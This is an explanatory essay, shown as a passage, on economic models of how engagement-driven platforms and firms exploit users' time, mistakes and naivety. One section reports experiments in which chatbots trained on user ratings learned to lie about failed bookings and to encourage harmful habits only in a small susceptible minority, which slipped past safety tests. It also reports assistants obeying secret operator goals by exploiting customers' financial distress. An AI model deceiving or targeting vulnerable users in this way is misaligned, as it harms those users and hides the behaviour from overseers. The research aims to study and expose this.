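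The platform needs to deliver the answer all at once. If the feed supplied evidence gradually, the user would leave on becoming 73% sure, because further certainty would not be worth the time. A single decisive item takes them from 50% to 92% without passing through 73%. Hébert and Zhong prove that if beliefs can only change gradually and there are only two possible answers, the platform can do no better than the user-optimal policy. In the example, the user would then keep the full gain of 0.24. With more than two possible answers, the platform's best policy can differ from the user-optimal one even when beliefs change gradually.

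### When the user ends up with nothing

The user does no better than with no information at all when three conditions hold:

- The platform can earn something by informing the user.
- Learning everything that the platform would like them to learn would take so long that the user would rather learn nothing.
- Information can arrive in jumps.

In the example, the second condition holds if the user values an hour of their time at more than about 1.44. If they valued it at only 1, the platform would make them completely certain. Certainty is worth 1 to them and takes 42 minutes of their time, which they value at 0.69. They would keep the difference, 0.31, because they would have nothing left to learn.

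This exception matters less if the platform earns money from time itself, since it can then waste the user's time after running out of things to teach them. Hébert and Zhong also consider a platform of this kind whose users can absorb information instantly. Although it could tell the user the truth immediately, the platform waits for a random time and then reveals everything in one go. In their example, the delay averages 30 minutes and again uses up the whole gain. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the user's limited capacity to absorb information.

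The claim about welfare has become more qualified. The first version of the paper (Hébert and Zhong 2022) covered only platforms that profit equally from all attention, and presented "welfare minimization" as an immediate implication of its main theorem. The 2026 version also covers other kinds of engagement and still finds that the user gains nothing, but adds that this result depends critically on jumps in beliefs. It includes the proof that gradual learning can restore the user-optimal outcome. Its abstract describes how the platform biases information and does not mention welfare.

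### Better information without better welfare

What the user learns depends on what the platform earns money from. A platform that profits from all engagement gives the user only information relevant to their decision, but more of it than they would choose. Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms are said to lead people into. Their more benign example is a teacher whose students care only about passing a test. If the teacher values everything the students learn, the best policy is to teach only what is on the test, but more thoroughly than the students would like.

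Other platforms may earn money only when users pay attention to something irrelevant, such as by clicking on an advertisement. With the usual measure of uncertainty, the user gets exactly the useful information they would have chosen for themselves, plus just enough irrelevant material to cancel out the gain. In the example, this would be about 7 minutes of useful content and 7 minutes of padding. The user cannot skip the padding because it looks like the content they came for.

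A platform can also take the gains from better matching. Suppose it learns which features of a phone matter to a user, which makes its advice more valuable. The user will then wait longer for the advice, so the platform can lengthen the wait until the user is again indifferent between staying and leaving. Engagement rises, but the user is no better off. The extra viewing that Aridor and colleagues found when Netflix improved its recommender is therefore consistent with both this view and the view that learning helps users, although a subscription service has less reason to keep people waiting.

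### What knowing each user's patience adds

Hébert and Zhong compare the platform's policy with the user-optimal one, and the difference shows that the platform exploits the user. They do not compare it with the policy of a platform that doesn't know the user's type, so their result leaves open whether learning the type harms the user.

We can make that comparison using an example with invented numbers. Every user wants an answer that the platform could give at once. *Patient* users will wait up to 10 minutes for it and *impatient* users up to 2, and all users know how long the wait is before they decide whether to stay. We measure the welfare of a user who gets the answer as the longest they would wait minus the time they waited, so a patient user who gets it after 2 minutes has a welfare of 8 minutes. Anyone who leaves without the answer has a welfare of 0. The platform earns the same amount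 from every minute of waiting.

A platform that cannot tell users apart can make everyone wait 2 minutes, which all of them will accept, or 10 minutes, which will make the impatient users leave. The platform earns more from the longer wait if over 20% of users are patient, because 10 minutes from a fifth of the users equals 2 minutes from all of them.

| Share patient | Platform's knowledge | Patient users | Impatient users | Minutes per user | Average welfare |
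|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Shares only (static) | Wait 2 | Wait 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | Each user's type | Wait 10 | Wait 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 40% | Shares only (static) | Wait 10 | Leave | 4.0 | 0 |
| 40% | Each user's type | Wait 10 | Wait 2 | 5.2 | 0 |

When 10% of users are patient, an uninformed platform has to set a wait that suits the impatient majority, so each patient user keeps an information rent worth 8 minutes. This rent disappears once the platform knows who is patient. The platform then gains 0.8 minutes per user on average, and users lose exactly the same amount.

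When 40% of users are patient, those users have no rent to lose, because the uninformed platform already makes them wait the full 10 minutes. Knowing types lets the platform bring back the impatient users by offering them a 2-minute wait. They get their answer, but the wait cancels out its full value to them. The platform gains 1.2 minutes per user on average, and no user's welfare changes.

The informed platform is exploitative in both cases, because the best policy for users would give everyone the answer immediately. But learning harms users only when few of them are patient.

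A platform that doesn't know users' types might offer them a choice, such as an even chance of an answer after a short wait or a certain answer after a longer one. With these preferences, no such menu gives the platform more than the better of the two simple waits, so this kind of sorting doesn't take away the patient users' rent as long as they make up less than 20% of users.

More generally, if an informed platform can hold every user to the value of their outside option, learning can never make rational users better off. The static policy also gives them at least that value, since they would otherwise leave, and learning can take away anything they were getting beyond it.

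Users do better when the platform cannot adjust how long they wait, just as the steady users gained because the platform could not dilute the useful item. A platform cannot change how long a film runs, so knowing a user's type may help someone choosing a film but not someone waiting for an answer.

The platform can find out who is patient by making everyone wait 10 minutes once and seeing who stays. As with the search for tempted users, repeat visits make the test worth running even when fewer users are patient. If each user makes ten visits, it is worth running if more than 1 in 41 are patient. The calculation assumes that impatient users who leave will return next time and that patient users don't hide their type by leaving early, though a far-sighted one might.

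### Catering to what the user already believes

Users may also arrive with different beliefs. In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) study an expert who wants to hold a user's attention and a user who wants information quickly. They find that when the expert and user start with different beliefs, the expert's best strategy is often "catering to the bias", or first providing signals that agree with what the user already thinks.

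An example with our own numbers shows why this can benefit the platform. A reader thinks a rumour is 80% likely to be true, while the platform thinks it is 50% likely. The reader will accept an average wait of 10 minutes to find out. If the platform takes 10 minutes on average whether the rumour is true or false, both expect a 10-minute wait. But suppose the platform takes an average of 5 minutes to confirm a true rumour and 30 minutes to refute a false one.

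- The reader expects to wait 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes.
- The platform expects the reader to wait 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5 minutes.

The platform delays news longest where readers think a delay is unlikely to matter. Its news is all true, but the early news mostly confirms what readers already believed.

The platform cannot continue like this indefinitely. If confirmation usually comes quickly, a reader who has heard nothing for a while will begin to suspect that the rumour is false, and may leave before the platform refutes it. The platform would therefore hold the reader for less than 17.5 minutes on average, or would have to speed up the contrary news as time went on.

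It is unclear whether catering harms the reader. If the platform is right about the odds, the reader will wait longer on average than they expect. But they also need the answer more than they realise, because their guess that the rumour is true will be wrong half the time rather than a fifth of the time. If the answer's value is proportional to the chance that their guess is wrong, it is worth a 25-minute wait by the platform's odds. The reader then gains from staying, even though they only break even by their own odds.

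Personalised news can also be one-sided in a model without gradual release of information. Hu, Li and Segal (2020), in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, study a news service that seeks to maximise voters' attention. Voters weigh the benefit of a better-informed vote against the effort of following the news. Personalisation gives voters with extreme views skewed signals, and the two candidates' policies then diverge even if both care only about winning office.

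Saeedi and colleagues also compare a platform that tailors its news to each user's beliefs with one that must give everyone the same news. Personalised news comes more slowly but is of higher quality. A platform that cannot observe beliefs engages both types of user at first, then caters to only one. Users of the other type then have less reason to stay, which suggests why quality is lower without personalisation. A shared feed must also move fast enough to keep users who would otherwise leave, as the 2-minute wait did in the illustration.

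Hébert and Zhong's example shows that better-informed readers are not necessarily better off. They report that in related models, including that of Saeedi and colleagues, the platform also minimises users' welfare as users would judge it at the start. If personalisation leaves every reader with no more than their outside option, none of them can prefer it to a shared feed by their own reckoning, and any who did better than that under the shared feed will lose out. Anyone else who depends on these readers' decisions still benefits from their higher quality. For example, voters who decide slowly but get the facts right may be good for a democracy, even if they would have preferred to spend the time on something else.

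### Commitment, rivals and users' understanding

Hébert and Zhong prove that a platform that cannot commit to keeping its promises can do just as well as one that can. These models seem to require commitment, since a user who waits for an answer must trust that it will come, and they raise the worry that an algorithm designed to provide reliable content might learn from users' behaviour to pursue short-term engagement instead. Under dilution, however, the user never expects any gain from the rest of the feed, so the platform has no promised benefit to withdraw.

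This also explains why the platform keeps users exactly as uncertain as they were at the start until the decisive item arrives. If they became more certain before then, further waiting would not be worth it and they would leave. If they became less certain, they would value the answer more, and the platform would have an incentive to prolong the wait. Users who foresaw this would not have stayed.

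Commitment matters more in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, by Saeedi and colleagues, which assumes that the platform can commit. The paper shows that when platform and user share the same initial beliefs, the best timing for releasing information depends on which is more impatient. If the user is more impatient, the platform releases information gradually, because someone who heavily discounts the future cares a lot about the chance of an answer now and much less about whether a late one takes 20 minutes or 40. If the platform is more impatient, it reveals nothing for a while and then everything at once. But when the time comes, such a platform would rather delay again, so users have little reason to wait unless something forces it to keep its word.

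Hébert and Zhong's stronger assumption is that the platform is a monopoly, so users can only wait for its information or do without. If users could get an equally good answer elsewhere in 10 minutes, they would never accept an average wait of 25 minutes. However, Banchio and colleagues find that when some users are naive, competition between a dominant platform and a rival never produces the best outcome for users.

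The models also assume that users know how often useful content appears, which real users can learn only from experience. Suppose the user in Hébert and Zhong's example believes decisive items arrive twice as often as they do. A platform paid by the minute could halve their frequency, and the user would still expect to wait 25 minutes. The actual average would be 51 minutes, and that time is worth twice as much to the user as the answer. The user would end up 0.85 worse off than if they had never opened the feed.

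A rational user who understands the platform's policy can't suffer such a loss on average. Hébert and Zhong can therefore explain why people spend hours on a platform and feel they got little out of it, but not why they would be better off deleting it. They contrast their explanation with that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who attribute the same heavy use to the user's impulsive self. A public policy of telling people how a feed works would help those who overestimate it, but not Hébert and Zhong's user, who already knows how it works and still gains nothing.

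## The view that learning lets platforms profit from users' mistakes

Users who understand how a feed works can leave if it would make them worse off, but users who make mistakes lack this protection. If a platform learns that a person overrates a certain kind of product or forgets about fees, it can profit from the mistake.

### Products that look better than they are

Acemoglu and colleagues study a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. A product is either good or worthless. The user cannot see which, but worthless products eventually give themselves away:

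- A good product never produces bad news.
- A worthless product without gloss produces bad news at a rate γ (gamma), and one piece of bad news settles the matter.
- A worthless product with gloss produces no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ (rho). After that it behaves like any other worthless product.

Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of mobile games, where good graphics and easy early wins draw players in and the company then sells them in-game purchases. The earlier version, published by Brookings, mentions credit cards with immediate benefits and delayed costs. In their model only worthless products are glossy, but they note that the results hold as long as poor products are more likely to be glossy than good ones.

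The user knows that gloss exists. Let μ (mu) be their belief that a product is good, and let g be the chance that the product, if worthless, is still glossy. While the user keeps buying and hears no bad news, these change as follows:

rate of change of μ = γ × μ × (1 − μ) × (1 − g)

rate of change of g = g × [γ × (1 − g) − ρ]

The belief μ rises while no bad news arrives, because a good product would produce none. It rises more slowly when g is high, since gloss could also explain the lack of bad news. g is pushed up as the lack of bad news continues and pulled down as gloss wears off.

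The platform always charges μ, the most the user will pay. The price therefore rises as long as no bad news arrives, whether the product is good or merely glossy.

Before it has much data, the platform knows only what the user knows. It offers the product with the highest μ and moves to the next one when bad news arrives. With data on many similar people, it learns which products are initially glossy for this user. It still cannot tell whether the others are good, although their lack of gloss is a favourable sign.

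The user reasons perfectly except that they do not realise the platform knows about gloss, so they infer nothing from which product it offers or what it charges.

### Why it matters how long the gloss lasts

The platform can use what it knows to steer the user away from a glossy product, one that looks better than it is, or to push that product while it still looks good. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that users gain from the platform's knowledge if the gloss fades fast enough and lose from it if the gloss lasts long enough. The platform earns more in both cases.

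We can put numbers on this. The user thinks that each of two products is 50% likely to be good, and a good product is worth 10 euros a month to them. One of the two is in fact glossy. Half of all worthless products start out that way. Without gloss, a worthless product takes a month on average to disappoint, and users stay on the platform for a month on average. Solving the model for the two extreme cases gives these amounts per user:

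| Gloss lasts | Platform knows which product is glossy | Shown first | Platform earns (euros) | User's net gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time at all | No | Either, at random | 6.02 | −1.02 |
| No time at all | Yes | The product without gloss | 6.16 | 0.51 |
| Forever | No | Either, at random | 5.73 | −2.40 |
| Forever | Yes | The glossy product | 5.75 | −5.75 |

Users of the uninformed platform lose money here only because we assumed that one of the products looks good but is poor. Averaged over all possible pairs of products, they break even, because the price matches a belief about the product's value that is right on average.

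If gloss vanishes at once, the informed platform starts by recommending the other product, which is two-thirds likely to be good. The user still thinks it is 50% likely to be good and pays a price based on that belief, so they gain on average. If gloss lasts forever, the informed platform starts with the glossy product and never has to stop recommending it. The user gets no benefit from the product but pays a price that rises from 5 euros a month towards 6.67.

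The platform has only a weak reason to prefer the glossy product. Whichever product it starts with, it can sell the other after bad news arrives, and it sells for the same length of time on average. The order matters only because the price climbs during a long period without bad news and falls back to 5 euros when the user switches. Starting with a product that won't disappoint avoids early switches. In the example, knowing which product that is earns the platform 2 extra cents per user and costs the user more than 3 euros. A refund rule that cost the platform 10 cents for each user who started with a dud would reverse its choice.

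A larger catalogue can make users worse off because it is more likely to contain a glossy product. If half of all products are worthless and half of those are glossy, the chance of finding at least one glossy product is 44% among two products and 94% among ten. With permanent gloss, an informed platform recommends a glossy product whenever it has one. The user's total value over their stay, before subtracting what they pay, then falls from 4.4 euros with two products to about 0.5 with ten. On an uninformed platform, it would rise slightly, from 5.6 to 5.7 euros, because users who came across an obviously worthless product would have more alternatives.

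Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that adding products harms users of an informed platform when gloss lasts a long time, the catalogue is already large enough and the products look about equally good at first. The last condition matters because the platform would have to charge much less to push a product that the user rated much lower than the others.

### Telling naive customers from careful ones

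In that model, all users make the same mistake, and the platform learns which products exploit it. A firm may instead learn which customers make mistakes. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) study what happens when firms use this knowledge to make different offers to naive and careful customers.

Their opening example is a bank that charges customers one fee for their account and another for overdrafts. Some customers overdraw much more than others, and the bank learns which ones. If these customers overdraw because they value the convenience, they will pay more for an account that offers it. When they are a minority, a bank that cannot identify them sets an overdraft fee that discourages useful overdrafts. Once it can identify them, it drops this fee and charges them more for the account, which raises total welfare.

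But customers may overdraw by mistake, for example because they mistime their bills. They don't expect to do this, so they won't pay extra for the account, and the bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee. If half the customers are naive, a bank that can identify them doubles their overdraft fee and abolishes it for everyone else. Each naive customer's loss rises from 2 to 4 dollars. Careful customers gain nothing because the bank raises their account fee to match. The bank's profit rises from 5.50 to 6 dollars per customer, while total welfare, which includes that profit, falls from 4.50 to 4 dollars.

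Two customers can therefore behave in exactly the same way, and the bank noticing that behaviour can be good or bad for society, depending on why each customer behaves that way.

Banks compete on the account fee rather than the overdraft fee, because naive customers don't expect to pay an overdraft fee and so don't look for a bank with a lower one. Banks use their overdraft income to reduce the account fee, which benefits careful customers too. When perfectly competitive banks learn to tell the two groups apart, careful customers lose this subsidy and naive customers face a higher overdraft fee. Both groups are worse off, and the banks make no more money than before.

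The effect on total welfare is not always negative. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that it depends on who bears the waste that firms cause when they try to profit from mistakes:

| Who bears the waste | Example | Effect of perfect sorting on total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | Lenders make loans too large, to earn interest that naive borrowers do not expect to pay | Usually falls |
| Careful customers | People give up useful phone calls to avoid extra charges | Rises to its maximum |
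| Naive customers | Car dealers sell useless extras such as rust-proofing | Does not change |

When lenders sort borrowers, they lend even more to naive borrowers and less to careful ones. Adding a euro to a loan that is already too large does more harm than removing a euro does good, so the harm usually outweighs the benefit. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that it always does if borrowers are "prudent", meaning that uncertainty about the future makes them save more. Studies find that most people are prudent.

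With phone calls, perfect sorting ends the waste, because a company has no reason to set traps for customers it knows will avoid them. The steady users in our earlier example gained for the same reason when the platform stopped showing them bait. Imperfect sorting can still reduce welfare if few customers are naive. In all of these markets, if sorting makes someone better off, it makes someone else worse off. Under a monopoly, naive customers lose even when sorting raises total welfare.

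Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of such targeting is limited. They cite research showing that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated people, and that credit card companies sent less educated borrowers offers with low introductory rates but high late fees. These patterns fit the theory, but education is also correlated with income and credit risk, which lenders would consider anyway.

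A firm can also learn which customers are naive by watching their behaviour. Johnen (2015) finds that this weakens competition, because each firm needs a large customer base to profit from what it learns and so has less reason to start a price war. In his model, forcing firms to share customer information with rivals would raise consumer surplus, whereas most privacy rules try to restrict such sharing.

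Asking for consent is unlikely to protect naive customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi report from further work that these customers consent too easily because they don't see how a firm will use the information. In *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (2023), Liu, Sockin and Xiong find that data sharing helps match people with products but exposes those with poor self-control to predatory lending. In their model, a right to opt out cannot fully protect vulnerable people, because one person's decision to share data also affects others.

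### Chatbots that learned to single out susceptible users

The firms in these models deliberately maximise profit, but software can learn to exploit susceptible people even when nobody asks it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed this in an experiment that trained chatbots to earn good ratings from their users. The training resembles training a recommender on likes, except that the chatbot recommends a course of action instead of a video.

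The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, they adjusted the chatbot to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The experiment covered four situations, including travel bookings and a therapy-like conversation about personal problems. In the first version, all users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. For instance, it learned to tell customers that their failed bookings had succeeded.

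The researchers then made most of the therapy users independent-minded, so that they approved of sound advice. Only 2% still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use. Through trial and error, the chatbot learned to encourage such habits in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice, because this earned the highest ratings. It identified the 2% from background information about their character, but Williams and his co-authors found similar results when this information did not describe them as gullible.

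Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot that targeted the 2%, because it behaved well with most people. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of travelling.

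The main weakness of this experiment is that its users are simulated. It shows that training on ratings can produce targeting if a few people reward harmful advice, but it doesn't show how many real people reward such advice or how strongly.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) followed it up with 11 models, all small by current standards. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot that gave advice about risky behaviour (correlation 0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

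To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one. They gave the chatbot the role of therapist, then added explicit descriptions of vulnerable users, and finally removed differences in how the two groups wrote. The results came close to those for therapy only after the last change. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and catering to it.

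Safety training helped in the therapy setting. Two mid-sized models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so very little. But of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues examined, only a test for flattery helped predict which models would become exploitative, and mainly in the advice setting. A chatbot could also raise its ratings without harming users, by asking them questions.

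In a commercial setting, someone may well give the system a motive to exploit users. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant had always recommended the refund, but after the secret instruction it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

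Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. Jiang and colleagues compared these customers with others who wrote that they felt calm or had plenty of money. Among the nine open-source models, the secret goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money worries than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. The models did not similarly single out customers who admitted that they didn't understand the product. The assistants therefore exploited hardship more than ignorance, whereas the economic models mainly describe the exploitation of ignorance.

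Such targeting is avoidable. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden option, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use customers' circumstances against them when money was tight. The newest Gemini model tested was about 20 points more likely to do this when customers were distressed, and also when they were worried about money.

### How quickly users would have to notice

The obvious objection is that people find out when something is bad for them. The model by Acemoglu and his co-authors allows for this. Unless gloss is permanent, every user who stays long enough will discover that a glossy product is worthless, so the outcome depends on how soon they discover it.

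In the two-product example, pushing the glossy product is profitable only if its gloss lasts more than about five months on average, even though users stay for just one. At that threshold, only about 8% of users would find out before leaving that the product is worse for them. If more would find out, the platform earns more by starting with the other product, and its knowledge of users helps them. At the threshold, the platform earns the same from either choice, but the difference to the user is about 6 euros. A slight change in how quickly users notice can therefore turn a large benefit to them into a large loss.

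This demanding condition makes the theory more convincing for some products than for others. A user can tell within a minute that a video is dull, but may take years to discover that a loan or a diet supplement is bad. The condition is easier to meet where good products are rare, because the alternative to a glossy product will probably disappoint the user soon as well.

Users can also notice that a product is bad more easily than they can work out why the platform recommended it. In the model, users who discover a bad product move on to the platform's next suggestion and trust the platform as much as before. Acemoglu and his co-authors leave open whether manipulation could survive once people get used to platforms that know so much. In one possible outcome they describe, users draw the right conclusions from what they are offered and treat any departure from the product they rate highest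 as a sign of manipulation. The platform then could not use its knowledge at all, even to steer users away from glossy products.

The bank's customers have to notice even earlier, because an overdraft fee affects their choice of bank only if they foresee it when they open the account. The fee appears on their next statement, and customers who learn from it make the mistake only once. The theory therefore applies best to people who keep making the same mistake, or to markets with a steady supply of new customers.

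Some evidence suggests that people fail to notice a hidden motive. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbot advisers had a secret objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Other users do become suspicious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes ChatGPT users who had noticed its flattery. Many believed that OpenAI had made it agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged, while others blamed the training process or the users themselves. But general flattery is much easier to spot than the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the 2% who got harmful encouragement had no way of knowing that the same chatbot gave everyone else sensible advice.

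## The view that behaviour misleads even a well-meaning platform

A platform can harm its users while trying to serve them, because it has to infer what they want from what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

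The example of steady and tempted users can also describe a well-meaning platform. A platform that took minutes as a sign of enjoyment would choose the same items as one that earned money from them. When few users are tempted, its learning would be just as harmful as the other platform's, but the policy would count as exploitative only if the platform also earned more from it.

### How an impulsive self prolongs a visit

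Kleinberg and his co-authors model a user who watches one item after another and has two selves. The reflective self wants a certain amount of content and then wants to stop. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one grips it. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
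- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this the content's "moreishness".

The reflective self wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. That adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. This adds p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p), unwanted items on average. The user gets nothing from them and loses W on each. Therefore

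value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it knows what will happen next. The user therefore visits only if

(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) ≥ W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 3 on average, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.5, so the user wants two items per visit. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

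| Impulsive pull (p) | Value of a visit | Items watched if the user visits | Does the user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6 | Only just |
| 0.9 | −5 | 11 | No |

The platform sees use double from three items to six and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. They prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the level of moreishness that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no gain. Hébert and Zhong's user also gains nothing, but in their model the platform wants engagement for its own sake.

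This user avoids any loss by staying away. A naive user would still open the app at a pull of 0.9, expecting to stop on time and have a visit worth 4, but the visit would be worth −5.

### Two users who look the same

The model also shows why more data may not help. Two users, "absorbed" and "hooked", have the same v̄ and W as before.

| | Chance of wanting more (q) | Impulsive pull (p) | Items watched | Value of a visit |
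|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Hooked | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Swapping p and q doesn't change the probability of any visit length. Even after recording thousands of visits by each user, a platform would still assign both users to the same type, although one gains seven times as much as the other.

Moreish content can be good for the user. Suppose that more gripping items are also better, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p. A visit is then worth 4 to the user when p is 0 and 5 when p is 0.5. Raising p further makes visits longer but lowers their value to the user, and when p is about 0.88 the user watches nine or ten items and gains nothing.

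Engagement can also mislead when people have perfect self-control. Suppose a user needs either two tutorials from a concise set, worth 4 each, or four from a padded set, worth 2 each. If the time spent on each tutorial is worth 1, the concise set gives the user a net value of 6 and the padded set 4, but visits to the padded set last twice as long. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is close to optimal for users.

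Asking people how they felt about a visit can help a platform tell whether they were absorbed or hooked. In the example, a ten-item visit is worth 14.5 on average to the absorbed user and −1.5 to the hooked one. Surveys are too scarce to guide every recommendation, but a platform could use them to learn for which kinds of content longer visits are a good sign, and rely on behavioural data for those kinds.

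Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest other clues. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish. The same is true if many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, because a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Showing more suggestions also makes it more likely that one will grip the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance, a page of ten has a 65% chance. The number of suggestions that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user.

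Without such measures, the user has to correct the platform, and may only be able to do so by using it less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but lets a different kind play for longer. The algorithm will keep choosing the other music unless they deliberately start it less often.

### Niche tastes that engagement never reveals

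Platforms may also fail to discover what someone would love. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche. Everyone likes popular items moderately, while a few people love niche items and everyone else mildly dislikes them. The user has no self-control problem and takes whichever item appeals most at that moment, or neither.

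Suppose that popular items are worth 1 on average, doing something else is worth 0, and one user in a thousand is a fan of the niche. In the model, a niche item is then worth 999 to a fan and −1 to anyone else. A user shown two popular items chooses one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, ordinary users choose one of the two recommended items 76% of the time, and fans do so almost 100% of the time.

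A platform that counts choices therefore gains only about 16 percentage points per round from finding a fan, because a choice counts once however much the user enjoys the item. It loses 9 points in any round when it tests an ordinary user. If it gives each round 1% less weight than the one before, which is roughly like planning for a hundred rounds, testing is worthwhile only if more than about 0.6% of users are fans. Besbes and his co-authors prove that, for any such weighting, if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items and so never learns who the fans are.

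Their alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item. It switches to two popular items once the user's choices make them look less likely to be a fan than they did at the start. Most ordinary users see only one mixed pair. Compared with showing only popular items, and with very rare fans, the policy has these effects:

| Weight on each round relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
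|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As the platform becomes more patient, the policy approaches the best possible result on both measures. Testing the niche item loses little because the popular one stays on the screen. Keinan and Ben-Porat's sceptics saw one item at a time, so they had no popular item to fall back on and left.

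The gain goes entirely to the fans, while ordinary users lose slightly. Its size depends heavily on the assumption that rarer tastes are stronger. If a fan valued the niche at 10 instead of 999, we calculate that the gain at a weight of 0.99 would fall from 53% to about 0.2%. But the conflict would remain, since testing would be worthwhile for users at about a tenth of the fan share that an engagement-maximising platform requires.

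Besbes and co-authors also simulated a simpler policy that doesn't require knowing how common or how strong niche tastes are. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then sticks to the type the user chose more often. When niche tastes were rare enough, this policy again gave users much more utility than showing only popular items, and a patient platform lost very little engagement.

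The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues partly fits this view. Better recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles but hardly changed viewing of the least popular half. A platform that follows engagement may find common niches and miss rare ones, though perhaps few people would enjoy the least popular titles.

Users in this model recognise a niche item they will love before they choose it, but in practice they may have to try it first. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) finds that people who discover their own tastes through consumption learn most when they experience one good at a time. When they experience several together, they cannot easily tell which one caused a pleasant surprise, and they may raise their opinion of a good they already overrated.

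### When some items provoke more reactions

As the example of controversial and educational posts showed, even a platform that aims only at the user's utility gets more evidence about items that provoke reactions. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* compares algorithms that differ in how they handle cases where users don't react. Each algorithm's average result approaches that of always showing the single best item, but the algorithms treat provocative content differently.

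| What the algorithm does | What happens to an item that provokes more reactions |
|---|---|
| Repeats an item until the user reacts | It appears less often, or about as often |
| Shows each chosen item a fixed number of times | It appears about as often |
| Gives longer runs to items with higher reaction rates | It appears more often, or about as often |

The first rule needs ten showings on average to get a reaction to an item with a 10% reaction rate, but only two for an item with a 50% rate. It therefore tends to show quiet items, which draw few reactions, more often than provocative ones, which draw many. This is contrary to the usual fear about feeds. In simulations with 100 items and 1,000 rounds, three algorithms all showed provocative items somewhat less often, with average correlations between reaction rate and number of showings from −0.23 to −0.33. Provocative items still collected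 more reactions in total, with average correlations between reaction rate and total reactions from 0.43 to 0.74.

Visible reactions matter because other users see them and creators compete for them. If inflammatory posts get the most reposts, creators have a reason to write more of them. And if people react more to creators who resemble them, an algorithm that favours the posts they react to will show them mostly posts from their own group.

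This is weaker evidence of harm to the individual user than the two-self model provides, because if one item is clearly better, the user still ends up seeing mostly that item. The effects on the wider community may be larger. The choice of algorithm also matters more when the platform handles missing reactions carelessly. One standard method keeps making serious mistakes however long it runs if it isn't adjusted for them.

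### Recommendations that change tastes

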